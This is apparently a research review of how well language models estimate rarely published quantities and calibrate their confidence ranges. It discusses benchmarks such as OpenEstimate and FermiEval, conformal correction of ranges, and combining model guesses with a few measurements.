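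As in OpenEstimate, more reasoning did not consistently help, but the models were much more overconfident than in that study. Their 95% ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. One reason may be that Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a published survey usually covers only sampling error and can be just a point or two wide. The models may have imitated such intervals instead of giving ranges that reflected their own uncertainty. The OpenEstimate prompt explained which kind of uncertainty to express and had the models compare several distributions before choosing one.

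The errors also differed in direction. Models tended to guess too high in OpenEstimate, but on the health survey's percentages, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. So models don't generally overestimate derived statistics.

Hobor and colleagues intended their questions to have no published answers, but some probably do. Some questions are about national obesity or diabetes rates by sex and year, and the source of those statistics offers such figures for download. Another asks what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, which is about Americans in general rather than an obscure subgroup.

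### Are health statistics easier?

The five-record baseline is not equally good in every domain, so o4-mini's high win rate in health doesn't show that the model benefits from how often health averages appear in print. It may well benefit, because a model that has read the average weight of American adults, and of people with diabetes, has a good starting point for estimating the average weight of a more specific group.

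Suppose a model is off by 10% on every statistic in two domains. Individual records have a standard deviation of 25% of their average in the first domain and 70% in the second, so the average of five records has a standard deviation of 11% in the first and 31% in the second. If the errors of these five-record averages follow a bell curve, the model's estimate is closer to the true value than the five-record average in 37% of comparisons in the first domain and 75% in the second. That difference is almost exactly the one between salaries and health, even though the model is equally accurate in the two hypothetical domains.

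The baseline is especially weak for rare conditions, because five records can only give a rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If 10% of a group has a disease, the baseline is always off by at least ten percentage points, and a model that guessed anything from 1% to 19% would always be closer.

Measured against a different baseline, a fixed guess of 50%, the models did worst on the health survey. Hobor and colleagues found that the models came closer to the truth than this guess for 60.9% of the survey's questions, compared with 65.7% of the job questions, 69.6% of the national health statistics and 88.9% of the personality questions.

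This comparison isn't fair either, because a guess of 50% is often quite close on the health survey, where the median true value is 40.3%. The personality questions are about how many people have extreme scores, which is presumably a small share, so 50% is usually far off. Models beat that guess 97.5% of the time when the true value was below 20%. A better way to compare domains would be to use the log error or percentage error of each guess, with no baseline.

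### Results by number of conditions

OpenEstimate's data would allow a better comparison. It includes statistics with no conditions, such as the average weight of US adults, which are likely to have been published, and statistics with three conditions, which almost certainly have not. If models did much worse on the second group, that would support the hypothesis that they estimate quantities badly when text rarely states them as numbers. But Renda and colleagues don't report results by number of conditions.

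The code and data are public, so someone else could run the models and make the comparison, but it would be a weak test. Of the 19 statistics with no conditions, 14 are about health, so a fair comparison would have to use only the health statistics. With 14 statistics in one group and 20 in the other, even a true difference of 30 percentage points in win rates could go unnoticed.

Adding conditions makes a figure less likely to be in print, but it also shrinks the groups, which makes their true values noisier and may make the groups less typical. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which tests how well models simulate survey answers, the median group shrank from 2,594 people with no conditions to 114 with eight. The researchers therefore decline to attribute the trend in their results to the added conditions.

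In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, predicted the judgments of different groups of people, and its error rose steadily as the groups became more specific. The researchers attribute this to sparse evidence about such groups in the training text, but noisier averages for small groups would also raise the error.

The nearest thing to the missing comparison is Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They used ten US datasets to ask, for example, how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana. There were 75 tasks with one condition and 94 with two to five. The score compares the model's error with that of an uninformed answer:

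$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{error of the uninformed answer}},\; 0\right)$$

When asked for probabilities directly, the best models scored an average of 41 on tasks with one condition and 33 on tasks with more. The hypothesis predicts lower scores with more conditions, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. The tasks with more conditions came from only four of the datasets, and their scoring was stricter. The uninformed answer gave every option the same probability in tasks with one condition, but in the others it could also be 0% or 100%, whichever was closer to the overall average.

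The choice of uninformed answer can change a model's score a great deal. If 10% of a group has diabetes, a model that answers 15% is off by five points. It scores 88 when compared with an uninformed answer of 50%, which is off by 40 points, but only 50 when compared with an uninformed answer of 0%, which is off by ten. Tasks with two to five conditions were all scored the same way, and their scores showed no clear trend as the number of conditions increased, though there were few tasks at each level.

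### Knowing only the overall average

Plečko and colleagues also scored a baseline that gave the true overall average for every group, regardless of the group's characteristics. On 63 of the tasks with several conditions, this baseline averaged 46 points, more than any model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

The models had a slight handicap because they had to choose among ranges five percentage points wide, and the researchers used the midpoint as the estimate. If 10% of a group has diabetes, the models could lose up to 25 points from this rounding. They also had to know the overall average, which the baseline was given. Even so, the result raises a question about OpenEstimate, which has no such baseline. A model could do fairly well on it by recalling a published average and adjusting it slightly or not at all.

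In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about happiness, trust, religion and politics as members of more than 600 demographic groups. Across 164 tests, the models' median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1. But when the researchers checked whether groups that gave similar answers in reality also did so in the simulation, the median score was only 0.06. The models came close to each group's answers but mostly got the differences between groups wrong. Only four of the 164 tests used a leading company's 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the medians are weak evidence about the best current models.

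*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) first found that, for three subgroups, simulated respondents did no better than using the national results as the estimate for each subgroup. A larger analysis of 30 subgroups, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, suggested that the models had some information about how the groups differed but got the levels wrong, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis. This resembles the results for counties, where probes of a model's hidden states could often rank places on statistics that the model stated inaccurately.

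### Published tables and stories about individuals

Plečko and colleagues found some evidence that publishing a statistic helps models estimate it. On questions with one condition, models did best on four datasets, which cover arrests, occupations, college degrees and the census. The exact statistics for the first three are on the agencies' websites. But these questions may also be easier, since they ask for statistics such as the share of men in an occupation, and anyone can guess that most carpenters are men.

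The researchers tested for memorization by checking whether models did better on questions whose wording was more predictable to the models. They found no relationship. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model's training data could have included a table of arrests but not the question.

They also tried to teach models the statistics without stating them. They sampled people from two of the surveys and had another model write a short story about each person. One story describes Ethan, a 22-year-old who works in a bookshop and has never tried marijuana. No story gives a rate, so a model had to combine many stories, as GPT-4 did with coin flips. Fine-tuning two small open models on these stories brought only limited improvement.

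The stories provided much less evidence than the coin experiment did. The 2,500 stories from the drug survey covered every combination of age, sex, race and education, so a group defined by three of these might appear in only a few dozen stories or fewer. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4, so a larger model with more stories might do better.

A cleaner test of the effect of publication would compare groups defined by the same number of conditions. For example, health agencies often publish diabetes rates by age, but probably not by blood mercury level, which the same survey measures. A researcher could pair groups of similar size whose rates differ from the national average by similar amounts, then search a large collection of text to confirm that only one figure in each pair has been published.

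## Do models give wider ranges when they know less?

Language models usually give somewhat wider ranges when they know less, but the extra width rarely makes up for their larger errors. Their ranges therefore tend to be least reliable where their guesses are worst. The calibration version of the hypothesis predicts this pattern for quantities that text rarely states as numbers. But models are also overconfident about some published figures, so the scarcity of written numbers may not be the cause.

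### Asking for more confidence

A model that can follow a confidence level should give a wider range at 99% than at 90%. Epstein and colleagues tested this with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. They used 500 questions to develop corrections and the rest to test models, mainly small ones from 2024 and 2025. Many of the answers, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, have probably never been written down.

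The models' 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time, and that share was roughly the same at every confidence level from 90% to 99.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed 37% of the answers at the 90% level and 36% at the 99% level, whereas a calibrated model would have missed 10% and 1%.

GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges had an average Winkler score of 238. This score adds a range's width to a penalty for missing, which is 200 points for each order of magnitude between the range and the true value. The ranges that missed must therefore have been off by about three orders of magnitude on average. A few enormous misses could account for much of this, because the test allows answers as large as 10 to the power of 100.

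*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found that ranges were similarly insensitive to confidence levels on other kinds of question. The questions had numerical answers and came from MMLU (a test covering many school and university subjects), medical exams, and FinQA (a set of questions about companies' financial reports). The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer.

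| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| Medical exams | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |

On the MMLU questions, the model gave much the same ranges whether it was asked for 60% or 95% confidence, so it was slightly underconfident at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. Coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true answer) can therefore be misleading when it is reported at only one level. On the medical questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini looks perfectly calibrated at 60% only because its coverage tends to be 60% whichever level is requested.

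In QuantSightBench, their test of numerical forecasts, Qin and Andriushchenko found that three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave wider ranges as the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 90% to 95%. But at every level, the ranges contained the true value less often than requested, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. When the researchers left the confidence level out of the prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

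### A slice of the possible answers

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for why coverage stays near 65% whatever level a user requests. They suggest that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution of possible answers, but that the model uses only a slice of it, which they call a "perception tunnel", each time it answers. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between attempts.

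Suppose β is 0.65 and the slice runs from the 10th to the 75th percentile of the full distribution. To give a 90% range, the model cuts 5% of the slice from each end. The range then runs from about the 13th to the 72nd percentile and contains 58.5% of the full distribution. If the full distribution is itself calibrated, then for a range that allows a share α of misses,

$$\text{coverage} = (1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

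As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches β and stops there. The table compares the formula with GPT-4o-mini's results.

| Requested level | Predicted coverage if β = 0.65 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

The fit is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for the theory. With 500 questions, each actual figure could easily be off by four percentage points. A model that always covered 62%, whatever the requested level, would fit the three figures slightly better.

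Another result fits the idea that the model's distribution is broader than the ranges it writes. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each power of ten, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. However, the average score at the 90% level got worse, so some of the new ranges must have been much wider than necessary.

The theory also assumes that the full distribution is in the right place, which isn't true when a model uses the wrong figure. The model that estimated the world's concrete production apparently gave the figure for cement instead, and using the full distribution around that figure might not have helped.

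The theory allows β to differ between questions, and under the calibration version of the hypothesis, β is smaller for unwritten quantities. Epstein and colleagues report only averages over all their questions and did not record which answers appear in text as numbers, so we can't tell from their results whether this is true.

### Harder questions

Bahaj and colleagues also show how much GPT-4o-mini widened its ranges when it knew less. The width of a range, as a share of its larger bound, averaged about 0.35 on the MMLU questions, 0.45 on the medical ones and 0.6 on the financial ones. For a range of positive numbers, 0.35 means the upper bound is about 1.5 times the lower one, and 0.6 means it is 2.5 times.

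The model gave wider ranges on the subjects it knew less about, but they were not nearly wide enough. Its average coverage was 68% on the MMLU questions and only 18% on the financial ones. The prompts apparently left out the reports that the financial questions referred to, so some of these questions may have been almost impossible to answer. If so, a well-calibrated model would have given ranges covering several orders of magnitude for them.

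Comparing models on the same questions gives a similar result. Hobor and colleagues asked models for 95% ranges for statistics that were mostly unpublished. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, and its ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 90%, and its ranges contained the true value only 9.5% of the time. If Haiku had widened its ranges in proportion to its errors, the two models' ranges would have contained the true value about equally often. Confusion about units may explain part of the difference, since a model doesn't widen its range to allow for an error it hasn't detected.

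Hobor and colleagues estimate that the models' ranges needed to be two to five times as wide to reach 95% coverage. But their formula extends the new range by two to five times the old width on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide as the old one.

The largest test of ranges from recent models, by Qin and Andriushchenko, used 1,000 forecasting questions based on news articles, such as how far the supply of silver would fall short of demand in 2025. Models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% range. None of the 11 models gave ranges that contained the true answer at least 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors, so current ones may do better still, but there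 seem to be no results for models released in late 2026.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that all the models gave wider ranges when their errors were larger. They take this as a sign that models partly recognise which questions are hard. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create such a pattern by itself. Suppose a model answers "50 to 150" to every question:

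| True value | Width ÷ true value | Error of the midpoint ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |

The relative width rises with the relative error, even though the model never changed its range. Dividing the width by the model's own estimate instead of the true value would have avoided this problem. The models may well have recognised which questions were harder, but this comparison doesn't show it.

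Models' ranges contained the truth about 86% of the time when they answered after one round of searching, but only about 65% of the time after five rounds. Qin and Andriushchenko think that models searched longer when questions were harder. If so, the ranges did not widen enough to compensate. But these figures combine all 11 models, so the drop may partly reflect weaker models searching more.

Coverage also fell as the answers grew larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. This may be partly because small answers are easier to cover. A range of 2 to 6 includes half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A range of 200,000 to 600,000 has the same ratio between its bounds, but it would still be far from the truth if the model was wrong about whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions.

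Comparing coverage between studies is also risky. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges had coverage of 65% to 73% on the forecasts when it received background information, but its 95% ranges had coverage of only 42.6% on the mostly unpublished statistics. The lack of published figures could explain the difference, but the forecasts also had no published answers when the models were trained. Hobor and colleagues also asked for a "95% confidence interval", which may have led to narrower ranges.

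### When the numbers are available

If missing numbers were the main cause of overconfidence, models would be well calibrated when the numbers are in print. Life expectancy is a good test, because the US government publishes tables of how many people die at each age. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 11 models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The researchers fixed the width of the range and asked the models how likely the range was to contain the true age.

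For a range of one year either side of the guess, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years either side, they were slightly underconfident. The models seem to have lowered their confidence for the narrower range, but by too little.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched their confidence to the difficulty of the questions much more closely than chat models did. If confidence had not changed with difficulty at all, overconfidence would have risen by about one percentage point for each point of difficulty. For the six chat models, it rose by 0.73 points on average, so their confidence changed only about a quarter as much as it should have. For the five reasoning models, it rose by only 0.17 points. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average accuracy was 54.2%.

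All the models may have read the life tables in training, so printed numbers were apparently not enough for the chat models. The reasoning models may have recalled the tables better or used them in a calculation. But the sample is small, and the reasoning models were generally more capable in other ways.

More reasoning doesn't always improve ranges. On the forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at the lowest reasoning setting to 73% at the highest, while GPT-5.1's barely changed. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, models gave wider ranges at higher settings, but coverage did not improve significantly. The results may differ because reasoning helps most when a model has relevant figures to work with. The models in this part of the forecasting test received background information, while those asked about unpublished statistics did not.

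A simpler test puts the numbers in the prompt. For *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories in which someone picks an object at random, and measured the probability a model gave to each possible next word. In the story with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

The problem appeared in more than one story. The researchers scored six models by how far their probabilities were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect score. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.50. Assigning probabilities at random would have scored 0.27, and putting all the probability on the more common option would have scored 0.47.

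The order of the options also affected the models' choices. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever option came first, regardless of the numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second. When Kensho, the company where the researchers work, repeated the test on newer models, GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first option. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, always chose the more common option.

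These results show that a model can be given the relevant numbers and still be badly calibrated, but they are only indirect evidence about ranges. The model had to continue a story in which the marble has one colour, not state the chance of drawing red. Always naming the more common colour gives the best chance of guessing right.

The calibration version of the hypothesis claims only that models are worse calibrated when text rarely gives the numbers. They could still be poorly calibrated when numbers are available. For example, a model could be overconfident about the marbles and even more overconfident about the weight of a full kitchen bin.

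*CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, is more relevant because one of its tasks is to estimate the average effect of a treatment and give a 95% range. On both of the test's exams, every model's ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and most models' ranges did so much less often. Each run included only 7 or 34 such ranges, so the figures for individual models are imprecise, but the models are unlikely to have all fallen short by chance.

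The answers to these tasks were unlikely to be in print, but a model could calculate a range from data. Models were still overconfident, which suggests that missing figures in the training text are not the only cause. *CausalDS* also separates ranges that were too narrow from ranges whose central estimate was wrong. Studies of unwritten quantities would benefit from the same distinction, since a model that confuses a kitchen bin with a wheelie bin has a different problem from one that gives too narrow a range around a reasonable guess.

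### More specific questions

Models should also usually give wider ranges as a question becomes more specific, because text is less likely to state the answer. OpenEstimate, the test built from derived statistics, contains questions that could check this, but no one seems to have published results, from it or any other test, on how ranges change as conditions are added.

*Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a small project on bird taxonomy, comes close to addressing this question. Six models estimated how many species belong to various genera, families and orders. For each group, they gave a low estimate that the truth should exceed 90% of the time, a middle estimate, and a high estimate that it should exceed only 10% of the time. The low and high estimates form an 80% range. The correct counts came from a standard list of the world's birds.

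The classification of some groups was stable, but taxonomists were still revising others, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than the other models on the stable groups, while Claude Opus 4.8's ranges reflected the uncertainty more accurately on the disputed ones. If this result is reliable, a model that is well calibrated on settled facts is not necessarily the best calibrated on unsettled ones.

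But the project had only 54 questions for each model. Its author warns that much of the difference between the best models is noise, and estimates that a reliable comparison of Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 would take more than 3,000 questions. Also, text does state numbers for the disputed groups. It may give several conflicting counts for *Accipiter*, from which a model could learn that the number is uncertain, but it offers no similar evidence about the weight of a kitchen bin.

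The project also checked whether the answers were consistent. A genus can't have more species than the family that contains it, so a model that gives a larger number for the genus must be wrong about at least one of them. The models answered questions about each group in separate sessions, and some of the weaker ones made this mistake. The same check could work for quantities that text rarely states as numbers, without anyone measuring them. For example, a full kitchen bin can't weigh less than the rubbish inside it.

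### Before and after assistant training

Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six open models before and after this training. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy once from the probabilities the models gave to each answer and once from the percentages the models wrote when asked how confident they were.

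| Average gap across the six models | Before assistant training | After, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answers | 6 points | 22 points |
| Written percentages | 39 points | 61 points |

Assistant training made the models slightly more accurate but made both kinds of confidence worse. The written percentages were already poor before that training. Ranges are also written answers, so they may have the same problem even when a model's internal probabilities are well calibrated.

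The assistant-trained models' stated confidence in an answer was also 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the conversation presented the answer as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Nobody seems to have tested whether models also give narrower ranges around their own estimates than around someone else's.

The training method may also matter. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small open model in three ways on the same data. Training it to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, even though the model had already been through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Further reinforcement learning made it more accurate, but without the same improvement in calibration. This is probably because imitation rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs, while reinforcement learning usually rewards it for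 choosing the best answer.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models are poorly calibrated because developers optimize what they measure and rarely measure calibration. They may measure the calibration of ranges even less often, since most popular tests ask for a single answer.

All of this would make models overconfident about written and unwritten quantities alike, but pretraining could affect the two differently. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on nearly all of its tests when they answered immediately. If such a model gives the same answer in 30% of its attempts at a question, that answer is right about 30% of the time. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. The models were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned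 step by step before answering.

Pretraining encourages this kind of calibration because it penalizes wrong probabilities. Text about a mountain often gives its height, so the model learns how accurate its guesses about heights tend to be. Text about a kitchen bin hardly ever gives its weight, so training rarely corrects overconfident guesses about it. The model might still learn to give suitably wide ranges from similar objects whose weights are in print. If it doesn't, it could be well calibrated on mountain heights but badly calibrated on bin weights, even before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

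## What makes a model's estimate safer to rely on?

The surest way to improve an estimate of a quantity that is rarely written down is to measure a few real examples and combine the measurements with the model's guess. Researchers can also widen a model's ranges until they contain the true value as often as they should, but this requires known answers to similar questions. Web search is less dependable, and in one small test it made estimates of mostly unpublished statistics worse.

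### Correcting ranges with known answers

*Split conformal prediction* corrects a model's ranges using questions with known answers, called calibration questions. Epstein and colleagues used a version from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), which has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a range for each calibration question.
2. Measure how far each true value falls outside its range. If the value is inside, the miss is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer bound.
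3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and choose one near the top.
4. Extend every new range by that amount at both ends.

With n calibration questions and ranges that may miss a share α of the time, step 3 chooses the miss at position

$$k = (1-\alpha)(n+1), \text{ rounded up}$$

Suppose a researcher has nine calibration questions and wants 90% ranges. Then k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so under the rule the researcher uses the largest of the nine misses. Say the model gave that miss by estimating 10 to 20 kg for a wardrobe that weighs 80 kg. The true weight is four times the upper bound, a miss of 0.6 on a log scale. The researcher divides the lower bound of every new range by four and multiplies the upper bound by four. A range of 2 to 4 kg for a full kitchen bin becomes 0.5 to 16 kg. If the bin weighs 5 kg, only the new range contains its weight.

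The rule works because, if a tenth question is of the same kind as the other nine, its miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the misses are ranked by size. There is therefore a 10% chance that its miss is the largest. Otherwise, the widened range contains the truth.

Nine questions are too few for 99% ranges, because the rule would need the tenth miss in a list of nine. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an imaginary, infinitely large miss to the end of the list, so the corrected range would be infinitely wide. Avoiding this takes at least 99 questions, since 0.99 × 100 = 99.

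Epstein and colleagues used 500 Science Olympiad questions to correct the ranges that models gave. On 500 other questions, the corrected 99% ranges contained the truth almost exactly 99% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's average Winkler score, which penalizes both wide ranges and misses, fell by 54%, from 238 to 109. At the 90% level, scores improved by an average of 25% across three models.

The corrected 99% ranges were calibrated, missing about once in 100 questions, but many were probably too wide to be useful. Each order of magnitude of a miss added 200 points to the score, so with misses this rare, the average score was roughly the average width plus twice the average size of a miss. Since the average score was 109, either the width or the misses must have averaged at least 36 orders of magnitude. The method adds the same amount to every range, and some answers in the test were extremely large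 or small, so a few such questions may have widened the ranges for all the others.

With a small calibration set, true coverage can also fall well below the target by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between calibration sets. With nine questions and a 90% target, true coverage has about a 13% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 questions, it is typically between 88% and 92%. Even then, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that coverage is below the target for about half of all calibration sets.

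### When the new questions are different

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. This assumption is a serious problem for unwritten quantities, because researchers usually know an answer only if someone has written it down. A correction based on the heights of mountains and the populations of towns may be far too small for questions about kitchen bins.

Suppose a model gives equally wide ranges for written and unwritten quantities, but its errors on the unwritten ones are twice as large on a log scale. A researcher who knows only the written answers widens all the ranges until they contain 90% of those answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the widened ranges will contain only 59% of the unwritten values. Adding a few unwritten quantities to the calibration questions would not solve the problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)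 explains that the correction is still too small if easier questions make up a larger share of the calibration set than of the new questions.

A test on language models shows that this happens in practice. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. For such questions, the method produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. The researchers chose the correction on one subject and applied it to another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, coverage fell well below the target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half.

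One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposed. If 10% of the calibration questions concern unwritten quantities but half of the new questions do, each of those calibration questions should count nine times as much as each of the others. Lin, Li and colleagues estimated these weights from the wording of the questions. This raised every model's median coverage and helped most where coverage had been worst.

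However, weighting can't help if the calibration set contains none of the quantities that text rarely states as numbers. A question's wording is also a poor guide to whether its answer is in print. A question about the weight of a kitchen bin looks much like one about the weight of a wheelie bin, but the wheelie bin's weight is more likely to be in a catalogue.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more direct solution, which is to calculate a separate correction for each group. For quantities that text rarely states, someone would have to measure the answers, but nine measurements are enough for a rough 90% range. Chuang and colleagues produced 15 such answers with very little equipment by filling cups and tins with marbles, sweets and coins. Those answers would suit other questions about small containers better than questions about the weight of rubbish.

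Raw data can also provide answers that nobody has published. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions in each of their four datasets for calibration and the rest for testing. The correction raised the coverage of the models' 95% ranges from at most 44% to nearly 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning setting and dataset. This is good evidence that the method can work without published answers, as long as the calibration questions come from the same source as the new ones. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but the rule needs 19 for a 95% range.

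### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Epstein and colleagues built ranges from token probabilities, a method that doesn't require known answers. They had GPT-4o-mini answer with only a power of ten and recorded the probabilities it gave to the 20 most likely first tokens. They started with the most likely number and kept adding the next most likely until the total probability passed the requested confidence level. Suppose a model gives 52% to 10 kg, 33% to 1 kg, 10% to 100 kg and 5% to 0.1 kg. The first two add up to 85%, so a 90% range must also include the third and runs from 1 to 100 kg.

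The table shows the average Winkler scores, where lower is better.

| Requested level | Written ranges | Ranges from token probabilities | Conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities gave better scores than the written ranges at the two higher levels, but the conformal correction was better at all three. Token probabilities still have an advantage for unwritten quantities, because nobody has to find or measure similar quantities first. However, the other two companies' models in the test did not provide enough probabilities for the method to work. The method also suits powers of ten better than a figure such as 4.9 kg, which may take several tokens.

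A user who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it the same question many times. Epstein and colleagues suggest asking for a 90% range each time, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. This would recover the full range if they are right that a model uses only a random part of its knowledge for each answer. They report no test of this idea, and they dropped a similar method because it needed too many answers.

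Repetition can't remove an error that every answer shares. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features predict an outcome, such as the sale price of a house. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models. If single answers have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of K answers is

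$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging 20 answers reduces the error by only 2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 78% if the errors are independent. Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than a single answer.

Shared errors also make the spread of repeated answers a poor guide to uncertainty. If a model always gives the figure for cement when asked about concrete, its answers will be very similar, and a range built from them will be narrow and wrong.

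Asking a model the same question repeatedly protects against occasional wild answers, but only if the user takes the median, as Chuang and colleagues did in their marble test. For Llama 2 70B, the mean of 30 answers had an average error of more than 4,500 times the true count, compared with 0.49 times for the median.

### Adding a few measurements

A handful of measurements can correct a model's guess even if nobody has ever written the number down. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two, in which the more precise one counts for more. If both follow bell curves, then

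$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{m/\sigma^2 + n\bar{x}/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + n/s^2}$$

Here m is the model's guess and σ is the standard deviation it states. The n measurements have mean x̄ and standard deviation s.

Suppose a model guesses that the average full kitchen bin weighs 3 kg, with a standard deviation of 2 kg. A user then weighs five full bins and finds a mean of 5.5 kg and a standard deviation of 2.5 kg. The guess gets a weighting of 1/2², or 0.25, and the measurements get 5/2.5², or 0.8. The combined estimate is (0.25 × 3 + 0.8 × 5.5) / 1.05 = 4.9 kg.

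If the true average is 5 kg, the guess has helped, even though it was too low. But the result depends on whether the model was honest about its uncertainty:

| Evidence | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Five measurements alone | 5.5 kg | 3.7 to 7.3 kg |
| With the guess, standard deviation 2 kg | 4.9 kg | 3.3 to 6.5 kg |
| With the guess, standard deviation 0.5 kg | 3.4 kg | 2.7 to 4.2 kg |

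In the last row, the overconfident guess outweighs the measurements, and the range excludes the true value. Since models tend to be overconfident, a user should widen the model's range before combining it with data.

Renda and colleagues tested this approach on the statistics in OpenEstimate, few of which were likely to be in print. They compared estimates from five records alone with estimates that also used o4-mini's guess. Adding the guess brought the estimate closer to the truth for 71.4% of the salary statistics, 69.6% of the company statistics and 70.4% of the health statistics. If the guesses had been no help, these rates would have been around 50%.

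With 30 records, the rate fell to 50.4% for health but rose to 81.6% for companies. More data leaves less for a guess to add, which explains the fall. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the guesses became more useful, because a win counts the same however small the improvement.

Zou and Liu compared models' guesses with the best statistical methods that use no guess. On 18 outside prediction problems with 20 observations each, adding the guess clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. A cautious method that used the data to set how much weight to give the guess limited the damage. Its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best alternative.

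Their study also included three problems that the researchers created from formulas in physics and economics, so the answers had never been in print. Without seeing the formulas, Gemini correctly identified which inputs mattered and the direction of their effects, but it got the sizes wrong. Its guesses still improved predictions on two of the three problems when there were 20 observations, but the advantage was gone by 50.

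### Looking the number up

Searching is the obvious solution when a model fails to recall a published figure, but if no one has written the quantity down, a search can only find related figures.

The forecasting test by Qin and Andriushchenko resembles the second case, because models could search only articles that predated the outcomes. Models answered with no help, with background information, or with a search tool. Background information generally improved their ranges, and search helped further, especially for open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Leading models gained less. GPT-5.1's 90% ranges contained the truth 76% to 78% of the time with background information and 74.6% of the time with search. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 70% to 73% and 68.0%.

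The extra searches probably didn't cause the lower coverage seen after more rounds of searching, since models chose when to stop and likely searched longest on the hardest questions. To measure the effect of searching itself, researchers would have to assign the number of searches at random.

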